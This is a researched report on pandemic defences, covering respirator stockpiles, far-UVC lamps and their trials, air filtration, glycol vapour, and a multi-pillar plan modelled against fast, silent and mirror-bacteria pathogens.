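A 2019 exercise had predicted that in an influenza pandemic, foreign factories couldn't meet American demand and other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the federal government sent out about 12 million N95s from its stockpile in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020, enough to give one each to about a quarter of 50 million essential workers. By 9 April, it was sending out the last of its protective equipment (Biesecker, 2020, *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty*).

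Some of the N95s were past their expiry date, and federal health officials had to advise hospitals on which were still usable. In Britain, about 21 million of the 26 million respirators in the pandemic stockpile had expired by the end of January 2020, according to a Channel 4 News investigation, though officials had extended some of the dates after tests. Western Standard's *Ottawa still paying millions to store expired pandemic supplies as stockpile shrinks* reports that Canada's public health agency had thrown away 8.8 million masks before the pandemic to save about C$900,000 a year in storage costs.

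Factories could not fill the gap in time. The American company 3M doubled its worldwide N95 production by March 2020, but it had kept spare machinery for an emergency. New production lines generally take three months or more to set up, by which time an unchecked epidemic that doubles every three days could be nearly over. In 2020, shortages lasted much longer than three months. The US government had supplied 92.4 million N95s to states, territories and tribes by 1 September 2020, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, but the US regulator still listed surgical respirators among the products in short supply.

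### What countries hold in 2026

The United States rebuilt its stockpile quickly once Congress provided emergency money. COVID-19 relief included $6.1 billion for stockpile supplies, mostly ventilators and protective equipment, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The stockpile grew from about 142 million N95s in late November 2020 (Wyoming Public Media, 2020) to about 540 million in 2022 (Federation of American Scientists). If 50 million workers each used one a day, 540 million would last less than 11 days.

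The number has probably fallen since. N95s with a five-year storage life that were bought in 2020 and 2021 expire in 2025 and 2026. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that runs the stockpile, still lists protective equipment in its *Inventory Overview* but gives no quantities. In fiscal year 2025 it closed two warehouses that had held such equipment, and for 2027 it plans to replace only "the highest priority expiring products", according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

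The federal government is also passing more of the responsibility to the states. ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) describes state and local stockpiles as the first source of anything available commercially, but says they have no dedicated federal funding. *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (Christie, 2026) assigns federal and state governments joint responsibility for products that are easy to buy in normal times but scarce in emergencies, which may include respirators. In March 2026, the White House and the health department were still discussing whether to offer the states protective equipment from the federal stockpile.

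American factories are better prepared than in 2020, partly because ASPR invested $908 million in making protective equipment at home. Textile World's *AMMA* (2026), a press release from a manufacturers' association, claims that its members can make 435 million N95s a year and up to 1.5 billion in an emergency. The association was lobbying for its members' products, so the larger figure may be optimistic. Even 1.5 billion a year would give each of 50 million workers only one N95 every 12 days.

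In Canada, by contrast, an audit published in October 2026 found 162.5 million N95s in the national stockpile, against a target of 6 million, according to Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026). The outlet is partisan but quotes the audit's figures directly. The stockpile also held 84 million expired items, nearly all protective equipment, and auditors expected about three quarters of the protective equipment to expire by the end of March 2027. CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026) confirms the write-off of C$331 million in expired or damaged supplies.

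The auditor general compared this to buying four litres of milk when you drink only one a week. That criticism makes sense for products in regular use, but a pandemic reserve is supposed to sit unused in most years. Cutting the stock to the target of 6 million, or one N95 for about every seven Canadians, would save money but leave the country exposed to a fast pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed rotating stock, with hospitals using the oldest N95s and the government buying replacements. This prevents waste, but only for as many masks as hospitals normally use. Elastomeric respirators would reduce the problem because they last longer in storage and far fewer are needed.

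Britain also keeps protective equipment for a pandemic, but doesn't appear to publish a regular count of its respirators.

Purchases of elastomeric respirators have been small. During COVID-19, the US government bought roughly 100,000, and its workplace safety research institute distributed them to hospitals and emergency services to study how staff used them. In 2024, Walker and colleagues recommended a first stockpile purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, to cover a large portion of frontline hospital staff. That would be less than 1% of the 30 million in the cheaper stockpile proposal. No government or philanthropic funder is publicly known to have bought close to 30 million.

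## Far-UVC in occupied rooms

Far-UVC lamps disinfect the air while people are in the room, so they could protect people who have taken off their respirators to eat or who never had one. In the best-known experiment, five lamps disinfected the air as effectively as replacing it 184 times an hour, compared with about 20 times an hour in hospital operating rooms.

That experiment measured live bacteria in the air of a test chamber, not infections. The few trials that measured infections, all in care homes, have given weak or unclear results. The only estimates of how far lamps could slow an epidemic across a country come from models.

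### How the light works

Older germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres. DNA and RNA absorb light strongly near that wavelength. As the 2026 review *Ultraviolet Sensing-Guided Biomedical Systems* explains, the energy bonds their neighbouring building blocks together, so the microbe can't copy its genes. The same light burns human skin and eyes, so engineers mount the lamps above head height and keep the beam near the ceiling, where it treats only air that rises into it.

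Most far-UVC lamps emit at 222 nanometres, a wavelength that proteins absorb strongly. The protein in the dead outer layer of the skin and the surface of the eye stops nearly all of this light before it reaches living cells. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues point out in *Far-UVC light* (2018) that bacteria and viruses lack this protection because they are about a micrometre across or smaller, so the light can pass right through them. The lamps also emit a little light at longer wavelengths, which penetrates further into the body, so the safer models have a filter to remove it.

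### The chamber experiment

Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. One air change brings in a volume of fresh air equal to the room's volume. Because fresh air mixes with stale air, one change removes about 63% of the particles in the room, and it takes about seven to remove 99.9%. Engineers rate other methods in equivalent air changes per hour. A lamp that provides 10 of these inactivates microbes as fast as 10 real air changes per hour would remove them.

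If an infected person keeps releasing a virus, its concentration settles at a level inversely proportional to the total air changes per hour. Raising the rate from 3 to 30 cuts the concentration tenfold.

In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues tested filtered far-UVC ceiling lamps in a sealed 32-cubic-metre room with three air changes an hour. They sprayed in *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously, waited an hour for the concentration to settle, and took air samples for 50 minutes. Then they switched on the lamps and sampled for another 50 minutes while still spraying.

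They compared three light levels with limits from two bodies. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) recommends at most 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours at this wavelength. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) allows 478 for skin. The table shows eight-hour doses at a height of 1.7 metres with all five lamps on, in millijoules per square centimetre.

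| Light level | Dose at the brightest spot | Average dose | Reduction in live bacteria | Equivalent air changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 415 | 78 | 98.4% | 184 |
| Medium | 26.5 | 4.1 | 92.0% | 35 |
| Low | 2.65 | 0.41 | 28.7% | about 1 |

The figure of 184 therefore comes from a light level that meets the American skin limit but exceeds the ICNIRP limit, even on average. The medium level roughly matches the ICNIRP limit at the brightest spot, and its 35 air changes an hour is still more than twice what a large portable air cleaner would achieve in that chamber.

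Both results are higher than laboratory measurements would predict. In *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (2020), Buonanno, Welch and colleagues found that 1.2 millijoules per square centimetre inactivated 99.9% of one airborne coronavirus, as much as seven air changes would remove. At that sensitivity, the average dose at the medium level should provide about 3 equivalent air changes an hour, and at the high level about 56. Eadie and colleagues measured several times more, using a bacterium that is harder to inactivate than the coronavirus. Light readings taken at one height may miss the stronger light near the lamps, but that seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

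The gap is even larger in an occupied room. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) installed four lamps in a room where staff cleaned mouse cages and measured the lamps' effect on an airborne mouse virus. A later paper on a Danish care-home trial cites 1,480 equivalent air changes an hour from an occupied room, at an average light level that should provide about 17 against the coronavirus. When almost no live virus is left, a small error in counting it greatly changes the estimate.

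A lower figure is safer for planning. In *Contra Binder on far UVC and filtration*, Jeff Kaufman, who has helped install lamps at a dance hall, modelled one small lamp in a 30-square-metre room, within American exposure limits. The median across 25 bacteria and viruses was 11.6 equivalent air changes an hour, with a range of 0.4 to 44. Far-UVC doesn't have to be tailored to a pathogen, but unlike a filter, it works much better on some microbes than on others.

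Laboratory aerosols may also differ from the droplets sick people breathe out, which contain mucus and saliva. Proteins in these fluids absorb 222-nanometre light and might shield a virus. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes far-UVC research, has awarded about $1 million to two teams to test this through its EXHALE programme. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) describes its team's plans to study influenza and the COVID-19 virus in aerosols from people. Neither team appears to have published results yet.

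### The risk of infection in one room

The Wells-Riley equation converts air changes into a risk of infection:

risk = 1 − exp(−q·b·t / (a·V))

Here q is the number of quanta of pathogen an infected person releases per hour, where a quantum is the dose that infects 63% of the people who inhale it. The volume of air another person breathes per hour is b, the time they share the room is t, the number of air changes per hour is a, and the room's volume is V. The exponential appears for the same reason as in the final-size equation.

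An 80-square-metre office with a 2.5-metre ceiling and two air changes an hour receives 400 cubic metres of clean air an hour. If one worker releases 100 quanta an hour, the air contains a quarter of a quantum per cubic metre. Colleagues who each breathe half a cubic metre an hour inhale one quantum over eight hours and have a 63% risk of infection. Far-UVC lamps that add the equivalent of 10 air changes an hour cut the dose to a sixth of a quantum and the risk to 15%.

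The equation assumes that breath mixes instantly with all the air in the room, but someone at the next desk also inhales some of it before it has spread out. Suppose this direct exposure adds 0.4 quanta over the day and the breath takes seven seconds to reach the neighbour. In that time, 10 equivalent air changes an hour inactivate only 2% of the virus.

| Equivalent air changes added | Risk across the room | Risk at the next desk | Risk across the room if the worker releases ten times as much |
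|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 15% | 43% | 81% |
| 35 | 5% | 35% | 42% |
| 184 | 1% | 25% | 10% |

The first 10 air changes provide most of the benefit to the neighbour. Going from 10 to 184 takes far more light and lowers the neighbour's risk only from 43% to 25%. Moving the desks apart or wearing respirators would help more. Far-UVC still has an advantage over filters at close range, because it inactivates some virus on its way to the neighbour, while a filter can't clean air until the air reaches it.

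Far-UVC, like respirators, protects less against a pathogen that people shed in very large amounts. With 10 added air changes, the risk in the last column is still 81%.

### Trials in care homes

The oldest evidence that ultraviolet light prevents infections comes from studies of lamps mounted above head height. Eadie and colleagues cite a 1942 study in which fewer children caught measles and mumps in classrooms with such lamps. In a later experiment, guinea pigs breathed air from a tuberculosis ward, and 9.5% became infected with the lamps on, compared with 35% without them. Other school trials in the 1940s were less successful, perhaps because the children also met on buses and at home.

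The guinea pigs could catch tuberculosis only from the ward's air, but people move around, which makes trials in buildings much harder. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, tested conventional ultraviolet units in four Australian care homes. They divided each home into two zones, which alternated between six weeks with the units on and six weeks with them off. There were 227 respiratory infections with the units on and 248 with them off. After adjustment, the rate was 9% lower with the units on, with a confidence interval from 23% lower to 9% higher.

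The trial ran much longer than planned, so the researchers added a second analysis, which found a statistically significant 12.2% fewer infections per week. This result deserves less weight because they had not chosen the method in advance.

The lamps could have cleaned the air very well and still produced this modest result, because the researchers put them only in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. If residents caught 30% of their infections there and the lamps prevented 70% of those, infections would fall by 21%, well short of the 50% fall the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

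A Danish trial of far-UVC had a more dramatic result but was much weaker. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) followed 635 residents of 12 care homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one got lamps in its common rooms, and one got them in its common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, infections that needed hospital treatment were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were 31% lower in the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, which could easily be due to chance.

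Adding lamps is unlikely to make them less effective. With one home in each lamp group and no random allocation, nobody can separate the lamps' effect from other differences between the homes. The home with the 88% reduction cleaned its common rooms every day, and most of the others did so less often. The count also included urinary infections, which cleaner air should hardly affect. One of the researchers works for UV Medico, which made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and name bias as a likely reason for the pattern.

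A better test is under way in Nova Scotia. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomises groups of residents to far-UVC or to placebo lights that look the same. According to Veeva's *Far UVC light devices in long term care facilities to reduce infections*, the trial covers three care homes, with 18 to 36 residents in each group. Like the Australian trial, it could find a small effect because the lamps are only in common areas. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) is a French team's protocol for a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet in nursing homes.

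### Estimates for whole populations

Supporters of germicidal ultraviolet sometimes cite an estimate that it could cut transmission by 30% to 75%. In *Are far UVC interventions overhyped*, a report for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, Bettle and Ruhl (2023) attribute this range to a modelling analysis of installing it in public buildings across the United States, and they warn that the uncertainties are large. With an R0 of 3, a 30% cut leaves R at 2.1 and the epidemic still infects most people, but a 75% cut lowers R to 0.75 and ends it.

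Any such estimate is the product of three shares: the share of transmission that happens in public buildings fitted with the lamps, the share of that transmission that is airborne, and the share of that airborne transmission that the lamps prevent. If the last two are both 90%, the lamps can prevent 75% of all transmission only if about 93% of it happens in those buildings, which is hard to believe when so many people infect their families at home. To prevent 30%, only 37% of transmission would have to happen there.

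The airborne share of transmission also varies by disease. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* (2023) puts it at 90% to 99% for COVID-19 but 40% to 80% for influenza. The report estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light together would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, though it says nobody can yet estimate the effect on a population precisely. A 68% cut divides R by about three, so if R0 were 15, R would fall to about 5.

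Economic models also depend on such assumptions. Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, modelled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany. In their model, the benefits in a normal winter were worth 30 to 290 times the cost in Switzerland and 10 to 110 times in Germany. In a severe pandemic, the ratios rose to between 1,000 and 20,500. Six of the researchers work for the consultancy d-fine and two for Pour Demain, a Swiss policy organisation. They declare no conflict of interest and mention no ties to lamp makers.

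The model calculates infection risk one room at a time. But a diner who avoids infection in a restaurant may catch the same virus at home a week later, and in a fast epidemic that would happen often. The ratios for a severe pandemic are therefore probably too high, although the lamps could be well worth buying even if the true ratios were a tenth as large.

### Safety and missing standards

Studies in animals and people have so far found no lasting harm from filtered far-UVC lamps, according to Eadie and colleagues. But the skin limits set by ICNIRP and ACGIH differ about twentyfold, and a building owner who follows the stricter one must use much less light. ACGIH's limit for eyes is about a third of its limit for skin, and the brightest spot in the chamber experiment exceeded it. But people rarely look straight up at a lamp for eight hours, so the average dose over a day is usually a better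 guide to the risk.

Eye irritation is the main short-term uncertainty. Longview Philanthropy, which funds work in this area, reports that Blueprint Biosecurity has asked researchers to find out at what level, if any, people feel discomfort, and why. The US government has funded a separate study of health hazards, due to end in September 2026, according to NIH RePORTER's *Testing health hazards from implementation of far-UVC irradiation*. Bettle and Ruhl want more data on long-term exposure and vulnerable people, and argue that rushing lamps into buildings could cause a public backlash against all germicidal ultraviolet.

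The lamps also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ozone can also react with other chemicals in indoor air, many of them from cleaning products and scents, to form fine particles. Ozone builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, where the lamps also reduce infection most. In the Danish care homes, the first measurements found ozone below the instrument's detection limit, but the researchers were concerned enough to expand their monitoring.

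No US agency has to approve a far-UVC lamp as effective before it goes on sale, unless the maker sells it as a medical device. This makes lamps easy to buy but leaves hospitals and schools without an official judgement of whether they work. ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, published a voluntary standard for infection control in 2023 that sets targets for clean air.

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that the missing evidence is slow to arrive because a company that paid for a large clinical trial would also help every competitor selling the same kind of lamp. Governments or charities will probably have to pay instead. Blueprint Biosecurity's plan, summarised in Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025), treats far-UVC as usable in the near term and makes ten recommendations for introducing it. The care-home trials make a stronger case for more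 research than for a rapid national roll-out.

### Price and supply

Kaufman lists a high-quality lamp at $2,500 and the Aerolamp, the cheaper model he uses in his calculation, at $500. He compares the Aerolamp's cost with that of the cheapest portable filter. The table gives dollars per equivalent air change over 11,000 hours of use, which he treats as five years.

| Room | Aerolamp | Cheapest filter at full speed |
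|---|---|---|
| 30 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $53 | $53 |
| 240 m², 2.5 m ceiling | $230 | $848 |
| 240 m², 6 m ceiling | $316 | $2,035 |

Far-UVC lamps compare better with filters in large rooms because the light travels further before it hits a wall, while a filter cleans the same volume of air per hour whatever the room's size. Kaufman used modelled light levels for the lamp, so the comparison still depends on uncertain laboratory measurements of how sensitive pathogens are to far-UVC.

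Even $500 is unaffordable in much of the world. A commenter on Kaufman's article points out that it is about nine times Nigeria's monthly minimum wage.

The speed at which factories could supply lamps is much less certain than the price. In 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities wrote that far-UVC light was hard to produce and that few customers had bought lamps. They expected that wide adoption would require far-UVC LEDs, which they guessed would take about ten years to reach the market. They roughly estimated that improving the air in all US commercial buildings would cost $214 billion.

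A simple calculation gives a similar cost. American commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor. One small lamp for every 30 square metres would mean 300 million lamps, which would cost $150 billion before installation. At an illustrative rate of a million lamps a month, factories would take 25 years to make them.

Protecting essential workplaces first would be more realistic. At one lamp for every five workers, covering 50 million essential workers would take 10 million lamps and cost $5 billion. At a million lamps a month, that would still take ten months, and finishing within 100 days would require 100,000 lamps a day. Lamps can therefore do little against a fast pandemic unless they are installed before it starts. They could also be useful every winter until then, unlike a stockpile of respirators.

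### Filters, ventilation and glycol vapour

Other ways of cleaning the air would be quicker to deploy. Opening windows costs nothing in mild weather, and many buildings with mechanical ventilation can bring in more outdoor air if the owner pays to heat or cool it. Where air circulates through ducts, a better filter can remove at least half of the particles on each pass, but Kaufman estimates that only about a tenth of the world's indoor spaces have ducts.

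Portable filters are the most obvious substitute. In the United States, people can build one in a few minutes from a household fan and standard furnace filters. Unlike ultraviolet light, filters also remove smoke and dust. Their weakness is noise. Kaufman found that running a filter quietly cut its output by about half, and he has seen people unplug noisy ones.

CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* describes a British trial in which 48 nursing homes received purifiers and 47 had none. The purifiers did not reduce respiratory infections. But staff mostly ran them on the lowest setting, and the researchers counted a home as compliant if its purifiers were on just 20% of the time. Two outside scientists calculated that the purifiers provided only one or two air changes an hour, compared with the five that US health officials recommend. The trial is good evidence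 that handing out purifiers to busy staff does little, but it was a poor test of filtration itself.

Far-UVC lamps are silent, so people have less reason to turn them off. Even so, the Danish researchers found several lamps unplugged, and they switched off the bedroom lamps at night because the purple glow could disturb sleep.

Glycol vapour might be the fastest option. Theatres already use glycols in fog machines, and a thin vapour of these liquids can inactivate airborne microbes. Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*, a secondary summary of that organisation's review, reports that in laboratory tests the vapour cut live pathogens more than 1,000-fold in an hour, equivalent to at least seven air changes. It also mentions a study from 1941 to 1944 in which hospital wards with the vapour had 90% fewer infections. It puts the cost at 10 to 50 cents a day for a room of about 93 square metres.

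A government could probably obtain glycol and simple vaporisers sooner than millions of lamps. But the ward study is over 80 years old, and a result that good from a single wartime trial needs repeating. Researchers would also have to check that people with asthma can safely breathe the vapour all day for months. They could do both now, at much lower cost than during a pandemic.

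## All the defences together against a pathogen designed to do harm

None of the four defences can reliably limit deaths by itself, but one may make up for another's weakness. Respirators, for example, could slow an epidemic until a vaccine arrives. The best-known plan for combining defences is the "four pillars" plan, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in October 2025. He runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder then called Open Philanthropy.

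A simple calculation suggests that the combined defences could save many lives if the pathogen is moderately contagious. But they would prevent very few infections if it is highly contagious, unless far more people had the equipment than do now.

### The four pillars

Snyder-Beattie's pillars are protective equipment (mainly elastomeric respirators), buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures. Far-UVC has only a supporting part because he doubts that lamps could be installed everywhere within two years. For quick protection indoors, he prefers filters and glycol vapour.

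Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that he has little hope of preparing a medicine in advance for every pathogen an attacker might choose. The Soviet weapons programme produced plague that resisted 16 antibiotics. But every pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and a physical barrier can stop it whatever its genes. He considers the lungs the weakest point, partly because their surface area is about 10,000 times that of the eyes. Barriers would keep essential workers alive, and the power on, until researchers found a vaccine or a drug.

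Three of the pillars have targets for the end of 2027, at a total cost that Snyder-Beattie puts below $1 billion.

| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's essential workers can get an elastomeric respirator within 24 hours | Under $500 million for the United States |
| Buildings | Ordinary people can refit a building within two weeks to cut airborne pathogens at least 1,000-fold | $5 million to $10 million a year |
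| Detection | Authorities recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it | Under $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | None | None given |

By late 2026, the respirator target was still far from being met. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues estimate in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* that 27 million Americans have jobs that can't be done from home and that society can't go without for three months. Their figure is lower than the Federation of American Scientists' count of 50 million essential workers because it leaves out jobs that could stop for a while. The 27 million would need about 33 million elastomeric or powered respirators. Hospitals, the armed forces and the national stockpile hold about 1.5 million suitable ones, and stock in factories, shops and private workplaces raises the total to 7.1 million.

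These estimates are rough because they rely on market reports and on surveys from as early as 2012. But even the highest estimate of supply, 12 million, is below the lowest estimate of need, 16 million.

According to Mulhall and colleagues, the US government bought 375,000 elastomeric respirators in 2021. It gave roughly 100,000 to hospitals and emergency services, and Mulhall and colleagues assume that the rest are in storage. They estimate that the people who make and deliver protective equipment would need only about 270,000, which national stockpiles could probably supply. The United States could therefore keep its mask factories open while most other essential workers waited for respirators. ProEquip, a non-profit funded by Coefficient Giving, is trying to build a private stockpile for those workers.

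Work on protecting buildings has barely begun. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview, he knew of nobody working full-time on improvised ways to keep pathogens out. His colleagues have since run a preliminary test in which tape and towels cut the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold, well short of 1,000-fold. Emergency managers still have no tested instructions to give the public.

Detection has advanced the most. Its main tool is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for a particular microbe. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes CASPER, a network that sequenced 1,206 wastewater samples from 27 American sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works with the network and receives money from Coefficient Giving, reports that the network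 once detected a single case of measles among more than a million people, but cautions that nobody knows how many cases it missed.

If infections double every three days, authorities would have to recognise a pathogen when about 0.1% of people have caught it to meet the detection target. The network's fastest result took seven days from sample to warning, during which infections would grow fivefold. The pathogen would therefore have to be detectable in a sample taken when about 0.02% of people had caught it. In 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected the system to be able to detect a pathogen at 1% by the end of the year, which he called "not very good".

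The sensitivity of wastewater sequencing also depends on the pathogen, as shown by a statistical model that SecureBio describes in *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. In an early version of the model, detection at 1% incidence cost about $19,000 a year for a virus like norovirus, which people shed in huge amounts, and $2.9 million a year for one like the COVID-19 virus.

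Medical countermeasures have no target date because Snyder-Beattie doesn't think anyone could develop sufficiently fast and general ones in two and a half years. The Bundibugyo outbreak supports his caution, since the first matched vaccine reached people at risk only on day 197.

### Multiplying the defences

If defences work independently, their combined effect on the effective reproduction number is:

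R = R0 × (1 − c₁e₁) × (1 − c₂e₂) × (1 − c₃e₃) …

Here c is a defence's coverage, the share of transmission it could act on, and e is its effect, the share of that transmission it prevents. Each bracket gives the fraction of transmission that remains. The inputs below are illustrative, and the table leaves out vaccines because they would arrive later.

| Defence | Coverage | Effect | Transmission that remains |
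|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Far-UVC | 10% | 70% | 93% |
| Antivirals | 30% | 30% | 91% |
| All three | | | 51% |

Together the defences cut R by about half, and respirators account for most of the reduction. With an R0 of 3, R falls to 1.5, and the epidemic infects about 60% of people instead of 94%. In a country of 100 million with an infection fatality rate of 1%, deaths fall from 940,000 to about 600,000, and they fall further if the antivirals also make infections less deadly. With an R0 of 10, R falls only to 5.1, and the epidemic still infects more than 99% of people.

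The next table shows the coverage needed to bring R below 1.

| What changes | R0 of 3 | R0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator coverage only | 76% | Not possible: R is still 1.7 at 100% |
| All three, with equal coverage | 50% | 84% |

These levels are far above what any country could deliver now. If coverage means the share of people who have the equipment, 76% coverage in the US is about 260 million people. The 7.1 million obtainable respirators would cover about 2% of the population and reduce R by less than 2%. Disposable N95s would add to this, but the national stockpile would last essential workers less than two weeks.

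Even when the defences can't stop an epidemic, they may slow it enough for a vaccine to help. With five days between one infection and the next, cutting R from 3 to 1.5 lengthens the doubling time from about three days to eight. A 100-day vaccine could first give full protection on day 130. Starting from 1,000 infections, about 160 million people, or 2% of the world, would have caught the virus by then, compared with 94% without the defences. This example assumes that half the world puts on respirators on day 0.

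### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the brackets assumes that each defence acts on a random share of transmission, but several may protect the same places and leave others exposed. Suppose half of all transmission happens at home. Everywhere else, people wear respirators that prevent 80% of transmission and sit under far-UVC lamps that prevent 70% of the rest. With an R0 of 3 and each defence covering half of transmission, the formula gives an R of 1.2, and 28% of people become infected. But neither defence is used at home, so the true R is 1.6 and 64% become infected. Adding lamps to a workplace where everyone already wears a good respirator helps much less than the formula implies.

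Defences can also fail together. If three defences each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 emergencies. A 2% chance that one event disables all of them raises the rate to about once in 50. A late warning would delay respirators and antivirals, and people who thought the disease was a hoax would probably refuse both. A long power cut would stop lamps, powered respirators and drug factories. Supply chains are another shared weakness. Snyder-Beattie says that some COVID-19 vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

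An attacker could cause such failures on purpose. Snyder-Beattie says the Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear strike, and he concedes that his plan would not withstand that combination. He mentions cyberattacks as another complication. His plan also assumes that governments can stop an attacker from releasing one pathogen after another.

Timing matters even for defences strong enough to end an epidemic. If infections double every three days, they grow 25-fold during a two-week delay in handing out respirators. Suppose the respirators then hold R at 0.9. Each person infected at that point still leads to about nine more infections before the chain dies out, so the delay also multiplies the final death toll by 25.

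People may also tire of the equipment. In the example with an R0 of 3, the epidemic shrinks if respirator coverage is just above 76%. If coverage falls to 60%, R rises to 1.3 and infections grow about 16-fold in 50 days. Snyder-Beattie expects people to keep their masks on if infection means death, which is plausible for the first weeks. But he acknowledges that condensation makes the masks unpleasant, and when he gave the interview he had not yet worn one for a full working week.

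Staying at home slows an epidemic, but it can also stop the services that keep people alive. Multiplying infections by a fatality rate leaves out deaths from hunger, dirty water or untreated illness. Mulhall and colleagues cite Liberia, where rice yields fell by 12% during the West African Ebola epidemic, and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because people feared infection. American meat processing fell by as much as 40% at one point during COVID-19, and a third of water utilities were short of staff.

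A loss of electricity may be the most dangerous failure because the other services depend on it. Control-room operators work close together and are hard to replace. If one infection puts a whole shift into quarantine, a company could run out of operators within a few weeks. Without power or running water, people would find it harder to stay home, so more would go out and catch the disease, and even fewer would be fit to work.

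Mulhall and colleagues suggest planning now to house key workers at their plants and to give the best respirators to people in crowded workplaces such as food factories. Such plans cost little and would reduce the number of respirators needed, though they would need testing with real staff.

### A very fast pathogen and a silent one

To show how fast a pathogen can spread, Snyder-Beattie cites the Omicron variant, which he says infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. With an R0 of 10 and five days between infections, the number of infections would double every day and a half. If infections kept growing exponentially from 1,000, the pathogen would infect everyone in about 35 days, or 49 days with the defences in the example. Even with the extra two weeks, a vaccine developer who needs 100 days would be too late.

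Those defences would stop such a pathogen only if people also cut their remaining contacts by 80%. Snyder-Beattie thinks a deadlier disease might make them do so. He argues that COVID-19 killed millions but was not deadly enough to provoke the most drastic measures, whereas countries contained SARS, which was about ten times as deadly, in 2003. But people with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill, which made isolation far more effective. Fear might not be enough to contain a disease that spreads before people feel ill. Respirators would help most if essential workers already had them at home.

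If a pathogen spreads long before it causes symptoms, people won't know to wear respirators against it. HIV spread for decades before scientists identified it in 1983, and people typically carry it for eight to ten years before they become seriously ill. An airborne pathogen that behaved this way might infect most of the world before hospitals noticed it. Far-UVC lamps and ventilation that run all the time would slow its spread even before anyone detected it, but few buildings have the lamps.

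The death toll would then depend largely on how early the pathogen was detected. If 1% of the world had already caught it, 80 million people would be carrying it. At 0.1%, 8 million would. Barriers could stop it from spreading further, but only a treatment could save those already infected. The long delay before illness would give researchers time to find one, though perhaps not enough. Effective drug combinations for HIV arrived in 1996, 13 years after scientists identified the virus, and there is still no vaccine.

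### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed DNA and proteins built from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* against trying.

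Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. It could infect people, animals and perhaps plants, and persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at between 10% and 80%. The range is wide because no one knows much about how such an organism would behave outdoors.

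R would be a poor measure of this threat, because people could catch the bacteria from the environment without meeting anyone infected. Staying at home would help only if the indoor air was clean. When two people both wear good respirators, the air that passes between them is filtered twice, but contaminated outdoor air is filtered only once, by the wearer's own respirator.

Exposure would also continue for months or years. Suppose an unprotected person outdoors had a 63% risk of infection each day, although the actual risk is unknown.

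| Reduction in exposure | Risk of infection over a year |
|---|---|
| 100-fold | 97% |
| 1,000-fold | 31% |
| 10,000-fold | 4% |

A respirator that filters out 99% of particles would only delay most infections at that level of contamination. With 100 times fewer bacteria in the air, the same respirator would keep the yearly risk of infection at about 4%. Snyder-Beattie thinks there is a decent chance that a 100-fold reduction would be enough, but a decent chance can't establish a ceiling on deaths.

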